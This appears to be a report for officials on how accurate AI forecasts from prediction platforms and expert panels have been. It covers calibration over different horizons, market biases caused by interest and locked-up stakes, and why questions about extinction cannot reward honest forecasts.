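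Prize money didn't produce especially good forecasts. About 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread over the possible answers, but the average score was well below Metaculus' usual level on numerical questions. When the forecasts were too optimistic, they were often far too optimistic. Prieto found more outcomes below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. A well-calibrated forecaster would expect four times as many in the second range as in the first.

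From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran another comparison of forecasts. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both expected far too little progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a collection of competition math problems. Forecasters on Hypermind underestimated progress the most. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt had the best-calibrated forecasts.

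Hypermind has a strong overall record, but evidently not on AI questions. Its traders may have had no special knowledge of AI, while Metaculus has for years attracted people interested in it. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters were still expecting too little progress.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts for forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. This was a structured panel, not a play-money platform. The institute recruited and paid the participants and gave them months to discuss their forecasts.

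The tournament is still a useful comparison for Metaculus and Manifold because its participants had what an unpaid crowd might lack. If they made large errors about AI anyway, lack of pay is unlikely to be the main reason unpaid forecasters make such errors.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened on four AI questions:

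| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

A single surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 tries. But all four results surprised both groups in the same direction. They all depended on how fast language models improved, so the participants probably made one large misjudgment that affected all four forecasts. For the same reason, multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities together, which gives about one in 30,000, would overstate how badly they did.

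The experts did better on AI, but the same tournament's climate technology questions are a reason to be cautious about that result. Both groups expected too much progress on those questions, and the experts expected more than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

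People who generally expect technology to advance quickly will look accurate on questions about AI but not on those about hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate.

Individuals in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the recent trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was no evidence that the median beat the trend rule.

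The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. "No change" is a poor forecast for an AI test score that doubles in a year, but the trend line is a quick check on any forecast of AI progress. If a platform's forecast implies a sudden slowdown, an official should look in the comments for a reason.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

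Participants in the tournament also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Longterm Wiki gives medians of 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, about an eightfold difference. An obvious way to choose between these estimates would be to adopt the long-term view of whichever participants had forecast the near future more accurately.

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks, and none was statistically significant. It had only 38 resolved questions, few of them about AI, so its measure of accuracy was rough and could have hidden a real link.

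Another reason to expect no link comes from *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If the worried and the unworried expect much the same in the next three years, events in that period can't show who is right. Neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

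An official therefore can't use the superforecasters' general record to justify the 0.38% figure, or the experts' better guesses about AI tests to justify 3%. Some of the tournament's questions for 2030 might better show which group is more accurate. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on AI risk, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

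### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The tournament's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their surprise at what followed is understandable. Later forecasters had seen several years of rapid progress. A website called AI Digest asked its readers for forecasts about 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results:

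| Question | Value shown to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the level of a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
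| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. Some were less bold than they look next to the original starting values, because AI Digest raised several of those values a few weeks after the survey opened, when results for a new OpenAI model came out. The FrontierMath starting value went from 2% to 24%, which made 40% a much easier guess.

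Most of these forecasters had some professional or academic experience with AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Despite these expectations, the group underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half.

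The outdated starting value for revenue explains part of that error. The real figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure would still have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, which is too low because revenue grew nearly fivefold.

The survey's questions about dangerous abilities bear most directly on safety policy. Forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models in each of four areas during the year. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts on these three would have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time.

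Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but the largest error would matter most to a government. According to Epoch AI, many respondents doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help creating such weapons. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025, so nobody could settle the question about it.

### One question on three platforms

Metaculus and Manifold hosted the same FrontierMath question as the AI Digest survey, which allows a rare comparison. In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%, and forecasters gave only a one-in-four chance to anything below 52%. The result was 40.7%, so the February forecast was a clear overestimate. By the last estimate, the median had fallen to 42.4%.

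Manifold's traders made the opposite mistake, much later in the year. In late October 2025, the prices on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* implied a 57% chance that the score would end the year at 35% or lower, and a 9% chance that it would end between 40% and 45%, which it did. Dividing the probability equally among the market's six bands would have given that band 17%.

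The February median on Metaculus came from 15 people, and only 22 had forecast by the last estimate. A small crowd on either site can be badly wrong about a benchmark, even over a few months, and the direction of the error isn't predictable from the platform. Neither result shows that Metaculus forecasters generally expect too much or Manifold forecasters too little.

### Forecasts that AI overtook in 2026

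The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of regular surveys, in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organizations. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Like the earlier tournament, LEAP is an organized panel rather than a play-money site, but it has collected some of the most detailed recent forecasts about AI.

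AI has already exceeded several of these forecasts. The median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of at least 90% by 2030.

The panel did no better on programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports on a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems in a hard coding benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

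The forecast did miss, but by less than five years' progress in a few weeks would suggest. A reader pointed out below the institute's post that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems between them. On a test this small, a few problems more or fewer can make a forecast look excellent or terrible.

LEAP also asked about time horizons, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a survey that opened on 20 April, when the best result was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8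 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Mathematics

The largest surprise came in mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. About a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, and that formal validation could take several years.

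The LEAP experts were closer than most. Todd cites a survey from December 2024 in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd, who expected faster progress than most people, had put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

The experts' 10% partly reflected how the Clay institute awards prizes, not just what they expected of AI. Many of those with low forecasts pointed out that the institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. They thought this made a YES ruling by 2027 or even 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI had done.

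Their other reasons look weaker in hindsight. Many participants with low forecasts thought that current language models couldn't produce deep new ideas and that AI would need an entirely new design. Those with high forecasts tended to point to the olympiad gold medals and rising FrontierMath scores, and assumed the trend would continue.

Todd describes a related mistake he made when extending trends. When a benchmark score is low, steady progress tends to multiply the score instead of adding a fixed number of points, so a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees two points of progress and predicts two more will guess far too low.

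### Whether forecasters still expect too little

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most over the past 18 months, while experts did somewhat better. Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, and so has some stake in this conclusion.

Judging long-run forecasts early also introduces a bias, because the first to fail will nearly always be those that underestimated progress. If experts predict that AI will reach a score of 75% by 2030 and it does so in 2026, the mistake is clear immediately. If progress is slower than they predicted, nobody can judge the forecast wrong until 2030.

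Questions with short, fixed deadlines avoid this problem. Forecasters erred in both directions on AI Digest's benchmark questions for 2025. The forecasts for the end of 2026 look more consistently too low. AI passed the experts' coding forecast about a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the companies had $100 billion by July. The evidence up to late 2026 therefore still suggests that forecasters, especially superforecasters, underestimated test scores and revenue.

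Some people did expect faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI systems that automate programming and then reach superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped create the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. Todd also judges that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that things they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

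The direction of the error depends on the subject as well as the forecaster. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on national output and employment by now, and Todd says they were right. AI Digest's respondents expected public concern about technology to rise much more than it did. An official who moved every AI forecast earlier because of the benchmark results would make some of them worse. For example, a forecast that a model will pass a difficult exam by 2029 is probably too late, but the same record gives no reason to move a forecast of mass unemployment earlier.

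Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, so a correction based on old errors may already be out of date. Between summer 2025 and the spring 2026 LEAP survey, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact about twice as much as experts did. They now expect a model to handle eight-hour software tasks, at METR's 80% success rate, by 2028, while the median expert expects this by 2030. Anyone who assumes superforecasters are still the most skeptical group would adjust this forecast in the wrong direction.

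Superforecasters were also the group most bullish about AI on a question about their own work. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a February 2026 LEAP summary in which their median forecast was that AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a forecasting test, by 2028. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 finding that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, because the institute compared current AI with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making it because it sells human forecasts.

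De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus' summer tournament in August 2026. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but the tournament's leaderboard is public.

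Most of the evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress comes from paid panels, superforecasters and surveys, not from Metaculus or Manifold. Metaculus was among the best calibrated in Steinhardt's comparison, but it was too optimistic about progress on FrontierMath in early 2025. If Metaculus forecasters already expect a benchmark result earlier than the trend line suggests, LEAP's underestimates are no reason to move the forecast even earlier.

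## How far ahead the forecasts can be trusted

Almost all the AI forecasts that have been scored were settled within a few years, but the ones officials see often concern 2030, 2036 or later. Direct evidence of accuracy becomes very scarce at about one year ahead for AI questions and about three years ahead for other subjects. Beyond that, officials have to rely on studies of other topics and on an understanding of what distorts distant forecasts.

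### Metaculus' scores by horizon

Metaculus keeps old forecasts, so it can score them as they stood a month, a year or several years before each question resolved. The Brier scores below (lower is better) are for the Community Prediction and date from when Metaculus's record covered 1,710 yes-or-no questions.

| Time before resolution | All questions | Score | AI questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
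| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.092 | 46 | 0.198 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 40 | 0.205 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 21 | 0.240 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 13 | 0.254 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 1 | 0.292 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | 0 | – |

On AI questions, the crowd's forecasts six months or more ahead did about as well as always saying 50%, which scores 0.25 (lower is better). There were only 13 questions at one year, so luck could account for much of that. At three years there was only one AI question. The crowd gave the actual outcome a 46% chance, while the Metaculus Prediction, since retired, gave it 92%. One question is too few to tell which method is better, but the retired forecast also did better across all questions a year ahead, scoring 0.111 against the crowd's 0.145. It therefore matters which of the two forecasts is meant when someone quotes Metaculus' long-range record.

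The one-year and three-year rows cover different questions, so their scores for all questions can't be compared directly, even though the three-year score looks better. A question can have a three-year score only if it stayed open for three years. Questions that resolved YES early are left out, so the three-year row has a larger share of questions where the event didn't happen, which are easier to score well on. If 16% of the 57 questions resolved YES, someone who forecast 16% every time would have scored about 0.134, almost the same as the crowd.

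The five-year score of 0.278 is worse than a forecaster would get by always saying 50%, but it comes from only eight questions. With so few, a forecaster who correctly gave each event a 30% chance could easily score that badly by luck.

### New markets on Manifold

Manifold has many more resolved AI questions. In August 2026, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* collected the site's resolved yes-or-no markets and compared prices three days after opening, halfway through, and three days before resolution. The 8-point overestimate in early prices mentioned earlier comes from this study. In markets that took about a year to resolve, the early price also added almost no information beyond the base rate.

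The author also calculated skill scores by topic, using each topic's base rate as the baseline.

| Topic | Markets | Resolved YES | Skill after 3 days | Skill halfway | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 6,146 | 36% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |
| AI | 4,215 | 32% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 37% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |

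Early prices in AI safety markets had only about a ninth less error than forecasting the base rate. That figure combines markets of all lengths, so early prices in the longest AI markets are probably less accurate.

The analysis has a serious flaw. The author left out markets that resolved within seven days or attracted fewer than three traders, but nobody can know which markets those will be when they open. This probably exaggerates the 8-point error. If a market is about whether an event will happen by December and the event happens in the first week, the market resolves YES and is excluded, while similar markets where nothing happened stay in. Grouping markets by length has the same problem, because a market that resolved after one year may have had a deadline five years away.

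After a reader pointed this out, the author tried to use planned closing dates instead, but found that Manifold overwrites them when a market resolves early. The author then said the post would return to draft. No corrected version seems to have appeared.

The 8-point average may also be a poor guide to AI markets. The sample included 6,082 markets on people's New Year's resolutions for 2024, of which only 16% resolved YES, and the author thinks they account for a good part of the error. It is safer for an official to ignore an AI market's price in its first few days, when few people have had time to trade, than to subtract eight points from every new market.

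### Distant prices lean toward 50%

Older research on cash markets found a different error, with prices too close to 50%. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) covers more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on the cash exchange Intrade. Events priced at 20% happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80% happened 87.4% of the time. The error was larger in political markets, where events priced at 20% happened 10.9% of the time and events priced at 80% happened 92.8% of the time.

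The lean was stronger in markets with more than 100 days left. Trading volume had no significant effect on it, so busy markets may have it too. The longest market in the sample ran for 649 days, so the study provides no direct measurement for a question about 2036.

*The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis on 188,509 Polymarket markets, found the same bias in every subject it covered, and the bias was larger at longer horizons. The average effect was modest. Correcting for it would change a price of 20% to about 18%, leaving aside any general tilt toward YES or NO. The results for two of the time bands were no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for markets on related events.

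The cash-market studies and the Manifold scrape both indicate that prices tend to be too high for unlikely events, such as an AI disaster by 2035. Their results conflict for likely events. If a market's price implies an 85% chance of general AI by 2040, the cash-market studies suggest the price is too low, while the Manifold scrape suggests it is too high.

### Why informed traders leave a wrong price alone

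Page and Clemen attribute the bias to the returns traders forgo while waiting for a payout. Suppose a cash market asks whether a certain kind of AI accident will happen within ten years, and a well-informed trader correctly puts the chance at 2%. The market pays no interest, but the trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere. At that rate, a dollar would grow to 1.04¹⁰, or $1.48, over the ten years, so a dollar spent on the bet must return at least $1.48 on average to be worthwhile.

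Call the market price *p*. The trader can bet in either direction:

- A NO share costs 1 − *p* and has a 98% chance of paying $1. It beats the alternative only if 0.98 is more than 1.48 × (1 − *p*), which requires a price above 33.8%.
- A YES share costs *p* and has a 2% chance of paying $1. It beats the alternative only if 0.02 is more than 1.48 × *p*, which requires a price below 1.35%.

At any price between about 1.4% and 34%, the trader knows the price is wrong and still has no financial reason to correct it. The range widens with the wait:

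| Years until settlement | Prices the trader would leave alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% to 6% |
| 5 | 1.6% to 19% |
| 10 | 1.4% to 34% |
| 20 | 0.9% to 55% |

Most of the range lies above the true 2% because betting against an unlikely event ties up a lot of money for a small profit. At a price of 15%, someone certain that the accident won't happen would have to pay 85 cents now for a dollar in ten years, a return of 1.6% a year. A distant accident can therefore trade at 15% even if every informed trader thinks it nearly impossible.

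This calculation assumes that traders hold their shares until the market resolves, but they can sell early. If the price fell from 15% to 5% within a year, someone who had bought NO at 85 cents could sell at 95 cents and make about 12%. But that profit depends on other traders pushing the price down, and they face the same long wait. Page and Clemen also found trades at extreme prices that their model rules out. They suggest that some people trade because they enjoy gambling or want to influence those who read the price. If so, the people still trading in a market years from resolving may be those who care least about its accuracy.

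### Interest payments

A platform can reduce this problem by paying interest on money tied up in bets. In March 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.5% a year on both cash and open positions. If that cut the trader's cost of waiting from 4% a year to 0.5%, the trader would bet against the accident once its price passed about 7%, rather than waiting for 34%.

Polymarket was paying 4% a year, enough to remove the cost in this example, but only in certain markets. According to blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions*, these included the 2028 US presidential election and questions about who will lead countries such as Russia and China. An official using a Polymarket price on AI should check whether that market pays interest. Both companies can change their rates at any time, so a trader can't count on ten years of interest.

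Intrade also paid interest, on balances above $20,000, but its prices for distant events still leaned toward 50%. Page and Clemen suggest that a bank rate may be too low for the best traders. A trader who expects to make 2% on each trade can earn more than 10% from five trades in a row, and gives up that return by locking the money into a long-term bet.

### Loans and play money

Play money has the same problem, because a trader can use mana for other bets even though it can't earn interest in a bank. A good trader may earn far more than 4% that way. In the comments on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), one user with a net worth of about 121,000 mana reported having made about 4,000 a month, or roughly 40% a year. That user would give up a much higher return by making a ten-year bet than someone with cash in a savings account would.

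In January 2026, Manifold offered 5% annual interest on open positions, but it soon withdrew the offer, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect the payments. It relies on interest-free loans instead. Every day, users can borrow back part of what they have bet, and Manifold deducts the loan when the market resolves.

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that loans are a poor substitute for interest. In its example, someone who values mana 1% less for each day of waiting bets 100 mana on a coin flip that settles in a week. Waiting costs that person 6.8 mana without loans and 6.6 with them. With interest of 1% a day, the cost would fall to 0.07.

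A week is too short to show how much loans can help, though. The post describes a system that lends back 1% of the remaining stake each day. At that rate, a trader gets back only 7% of the stake after a week, but 63% after 100 days and 97% after a year. This removes much of the disadvantage of tying up a stake in a ten-year bet. The table applies this rule to the trader who correctly puts the chance at 2%, assuming no limit on borrowing.

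| What the trader could earn on other bets | Prices left alone without loans | Prices left alone with loans |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 1.4% to 34% | 2.0% to 3.5% |
| 20% a year | 0.3% to 84% | 1.5% to 24% |
| 40% a year | 0.1% to 97% | 0.6% to 72% |

Loans nearly solve the problem for traders with few better uses for their mana, but it largely remains for the most successful traders, whose opinions would improve the price most.

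Manifold also limits borrowing. According to its help page in April 2026, users without a paid membership can borrow no more in total than their equity, which is the value of their positions minus what they already owe. Loans on a single market can't exceed 5% of equity, and only markets with more than ten traders qualify. In the thin market described earlier, lowering the price from 5% to 1% took 5,591 mana, and a trader with equity of 10,000 could borrow back only 500 of that.

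Once traders reach the overall limit, any new long-term bet ties up their mana in full. One user complained that such a limit, without interest payments, pushes people toward short-term markets. Another, who had reached the limit, saw a return of more than 5% in a three-year market but had no mana left to invest. Paying members can take out extra loans, but the interest of 0.03% a day compounds to about 11.6% a year, which is far too much for a ten-year bet.

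Hypermind's traders probably face a similar drawback, since they get no refills and compete for prizes every year. Metaculus forecasters don't, because they stake nothing. This is a good reason to prefer a Metaculus forecast to a market price for an unlikely event ten years away, even though the reward for accuracy is weak that far ahead.

### Whether something will happen, and when

Many AI questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. A low probability can then mean that forecasters doubt it will ever happen, or that they expect it later. The two can be separated by multiplying:

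chance by a given date = chance that it happens at all × chance that it happens by that date, if it happens.

Suppose a market gives general AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030. Traders might be 95% sure that it will arrive eventually and, if it does, give it a 42% chance of arriving by 2030. Or they might give it only a 50% chance of ever arriving, but an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 if it does. In the first case, a government will almost certainly need a licensing regime and has to decide how soon. In the second, it may never need one, but if it does, it will probably need it soon.

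Distinguishing these cases requires forecasts for several deadlines. In the yearly AGI markets described earlier, Manifold's traders gave a 34% chance of arrival before 2028 and 79% before 2038. Together, these prices imply a 43% chance that AGI would come before 2028 if it came before 2038 (34 divided by 79). The 34% alone might have suggested that traders were sceptical about AGI. Having to lock up mana may have distorted the later price more than the earlier one, so the 43% figure is only approximate.

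Traders seem to know much more about whether events will happen than about when. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) studied multi-deadline Polymarket questions about geopolitical conflicts. A week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, traders expected a strike but not so soon, giving it a 20% chance by that date, 63% by the end of March and 75% by the end of the year.

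Across 282 such sets of deadlines, only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. Compared with simple baselines, prices reduced the error about whether an event would happen by 28% and the error about when by 9%, though the second figure is uncertain enough that the true improvement could be zero. One day before the first news report, the main contract was at 50% or higher for only 56% of unscheduled events, but for all 51 of the central bank decisions that Fan and colleagues used for comparison.

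Fan and colleagues studied markets on wars and ceasefires, often with deadlines weeks apart. When they used a price of at least 50% as a warning of an event within seven days, only 24% of warnings from a single contract were right. Combining all the deadlines raised this to 45%, but caught fewer of the events. The exact figures may not carry over to AI, but they are a reason not to treat a high price as a sign that something is about to happen.

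Sometimes an official has a forecast for only one deadline and needs the chance for a shorter period. If a market gives an AI incident a 40% chance within four years, and the risk is the same each year, the chance for the first year is 1 − 0.6^(1/4), or 12%. Fan and colleagues used an even spread of this kind as their baseline for timing, and traders barely improved on it. But if AI systems are becoming more dangerous, more of the risk falls in the later years, and 12% is too high for the first.

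### Forecasts over 25 years

Nobody can yet score today's AI forecasts that look ten or more years ahead, and older forecasts on other subjects are often impossible to score. In *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy explains that many were too vague to judge or depended on statistics that governments no longer collect reliably.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is a rare exception. In 1988 and 1997, the researchers asked specialists and other well-educated people which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked which national borders would change. By 2022 they could score all the answers. The comparison column shows the score from giving every country the average rate of change for the period.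 Nobody could have known that rate in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Average rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

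After 25 years, the nuclear experts' forecasts still had about half the error of simply predicting the average rate. They had given the countries that went nuclear an average chance of 72%, and the others 9%. On borders, experts did no better than anyone else, and the advantage over the average rate shrank from about a third at five and ten years to about an eighth at 25.

Useful forecasts over 25 years are therefore possible on some subjects, but Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly and have known warning signs. They write that the study loaded "the methodological dice" in the forecasters' favor. Only 47 people took part, and the nuclear results depend heavily on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. A forecaster in 1997 could see which governments had weapons programs. General AI has no comparable list of past cases, and it has developed quickly.

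The study also suggests a way to check any set of AI forecasts with different horizons. If a risk stays constant and has a 10% chance of happening in five years, it has a 19% chance in ten years and a 41% chance in 25. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, most forecasters who started at 10% or higher raised their forecasts for longer horizons by less than a constant risk would imply. An official who sees 10% for the next five years and 12% for the next 25 should look for a reason why the risk would nearly disappear after the first five.

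The 1997 group also forecast the chance of nuclear war. The proliferation experts put it at 11% over 25 years and the others put it at 18%, so the experts scored better when no war came. Their 100-year forecasts were nearly the same, at 40% and 42%, so the experts' better record doesn't help in choosing between long-range forecasts. The 2022 existential risk tournament had the same problem.

Even that record depended on a single outcome. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse on the question than the non-experts, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. Low forecasts look good after twenty-five years without a nuclear war, whether the risk was tiny or the world was lucky.

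## Catastrophe questions that can never pay out

Some of the 1997 forecasters would probably have survived a nuclear war, so researchers could still have scored them. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Forecasters who think extinction is likely can therefore never collect a reward for being right, and this changes which forecast earns the largest reward.

### Why zero always scores best

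Suppose a forecaster believes extinction has probability *x* and publishes the probability *q*. On an ordinary question, the expected Brier score (lower is better) would be

*x*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *x*)*q*².

This is smallest when *q* = *x*, so honesty pays. The term *x*(1 − *q*)² is the penalty for having said too little when the event happens. After an extinction nobody can impose that penalty, which leaves only

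(1 − *x*)*q*².

That is smallest at *q* = 0, whatever *x* is. A forecaster who is 90% sure that humanity will die out still gets the best expected score by saying 0%. Metaculus's logarithmic scoring has the same flaw.

The temptation to understate the risk is weak for forecasters who think it is small and stronger for those who think it is large. Someone who believes 10% and says so expects a penalty of 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.009. Someone who honestly says 50% expects 0.5 × 0.5², or 0.125.

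The incentive also weakens well before the last human dies, because a score is worth little if the platform has closed or its users are struggling to find food. Let *s* be the share of a reward's usual value that would remain after the catastrophe. The best forecast is then

*q* = *xs* / (*xs* + 1 − *x*).

A forecaster who believes a catastrophe has a 20% chance should say 18% if rewards would keep nine-tenths of their value afterward, 11% if they would keep half, and 2% if they would keep a tenth.

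### Why real money doesn't help

Nobody can win by betting YES in an extinction market, as *Probability of AI-caused disaster* points out, because a YES share pays only when its owner is dead, while a NO share pays whenever its owner is alive to spend the money.

A NO share in an extinction market should cost as much as a safe bond that pays the same sum on the same day, whether traders put extinction at 0.1% or 50%. Extinction would make both worthless, so its probability reduces their value equally. For the same reason, a trader who fears extinction has no more reason to avoid NO shares than to avoid keeping money in the bank. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, show that the relative price of any two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on what investors expect in futures where money still has value.

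Larger stakes only make it more expensive to bet on a catastrophe one fears. According to The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered colleagues a wager before the first atomic test on whether the blast would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Betting on the whole world was not worthwhile at any stake, because nobody could have collected the winnings.

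A loan would work better, because the worried person gets the money first. Suppose Dana believes extinction has a 20% chance within ten years, and savings earn 4% a year. If Dana borrows $100 from a sceptic and repays it only if humanity survives, any repayment below $185 is a good deal for Dana, and any repayment above $148 is a good deal for the sceptic. Prediction markets can't offer this, because traders pay when they buy. The sceptic would also have to trust Dana to have the money in ten years. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* argues that heavy borrowing is bad advice even for people who expect a disaster soon, because it leaves them much worse off if humanity survives.

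### Why the published numbers aren't zero

In late October 2026, the Metaculus forecast was a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after general AI arrives. A June 2026 listing on Accrue showed a Manifold market with 814 traders priced at 14% on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100. The two figures cover very different periods, so they don't necessarily conflict. If forecasters and traders cared only about rewards, both figures would be close to zero, because nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction.

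On Metaculus, the main explanation is probably that honesty costs little and forecasters stake nothing. On Manifold there are several others:

- **Waiting.** Locking up mana for decades is unattractive, which can hold the price too high. At 14%, someone who bought NO in 2026 would earn about 0.2% a year until 2100.
- **Resale.** A trader can buy YES now and sell it at a profit if other people become more worried.
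- **Unusual outcomes.** In the discussion of Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, its creator notes that the market would resolve YES if every human had been uploaded to a computer, because the rules count only biological humans. The uploaded traders could then collect.
- **Self-expression.** Mana is cheap, and some people simply want to register an opinion.

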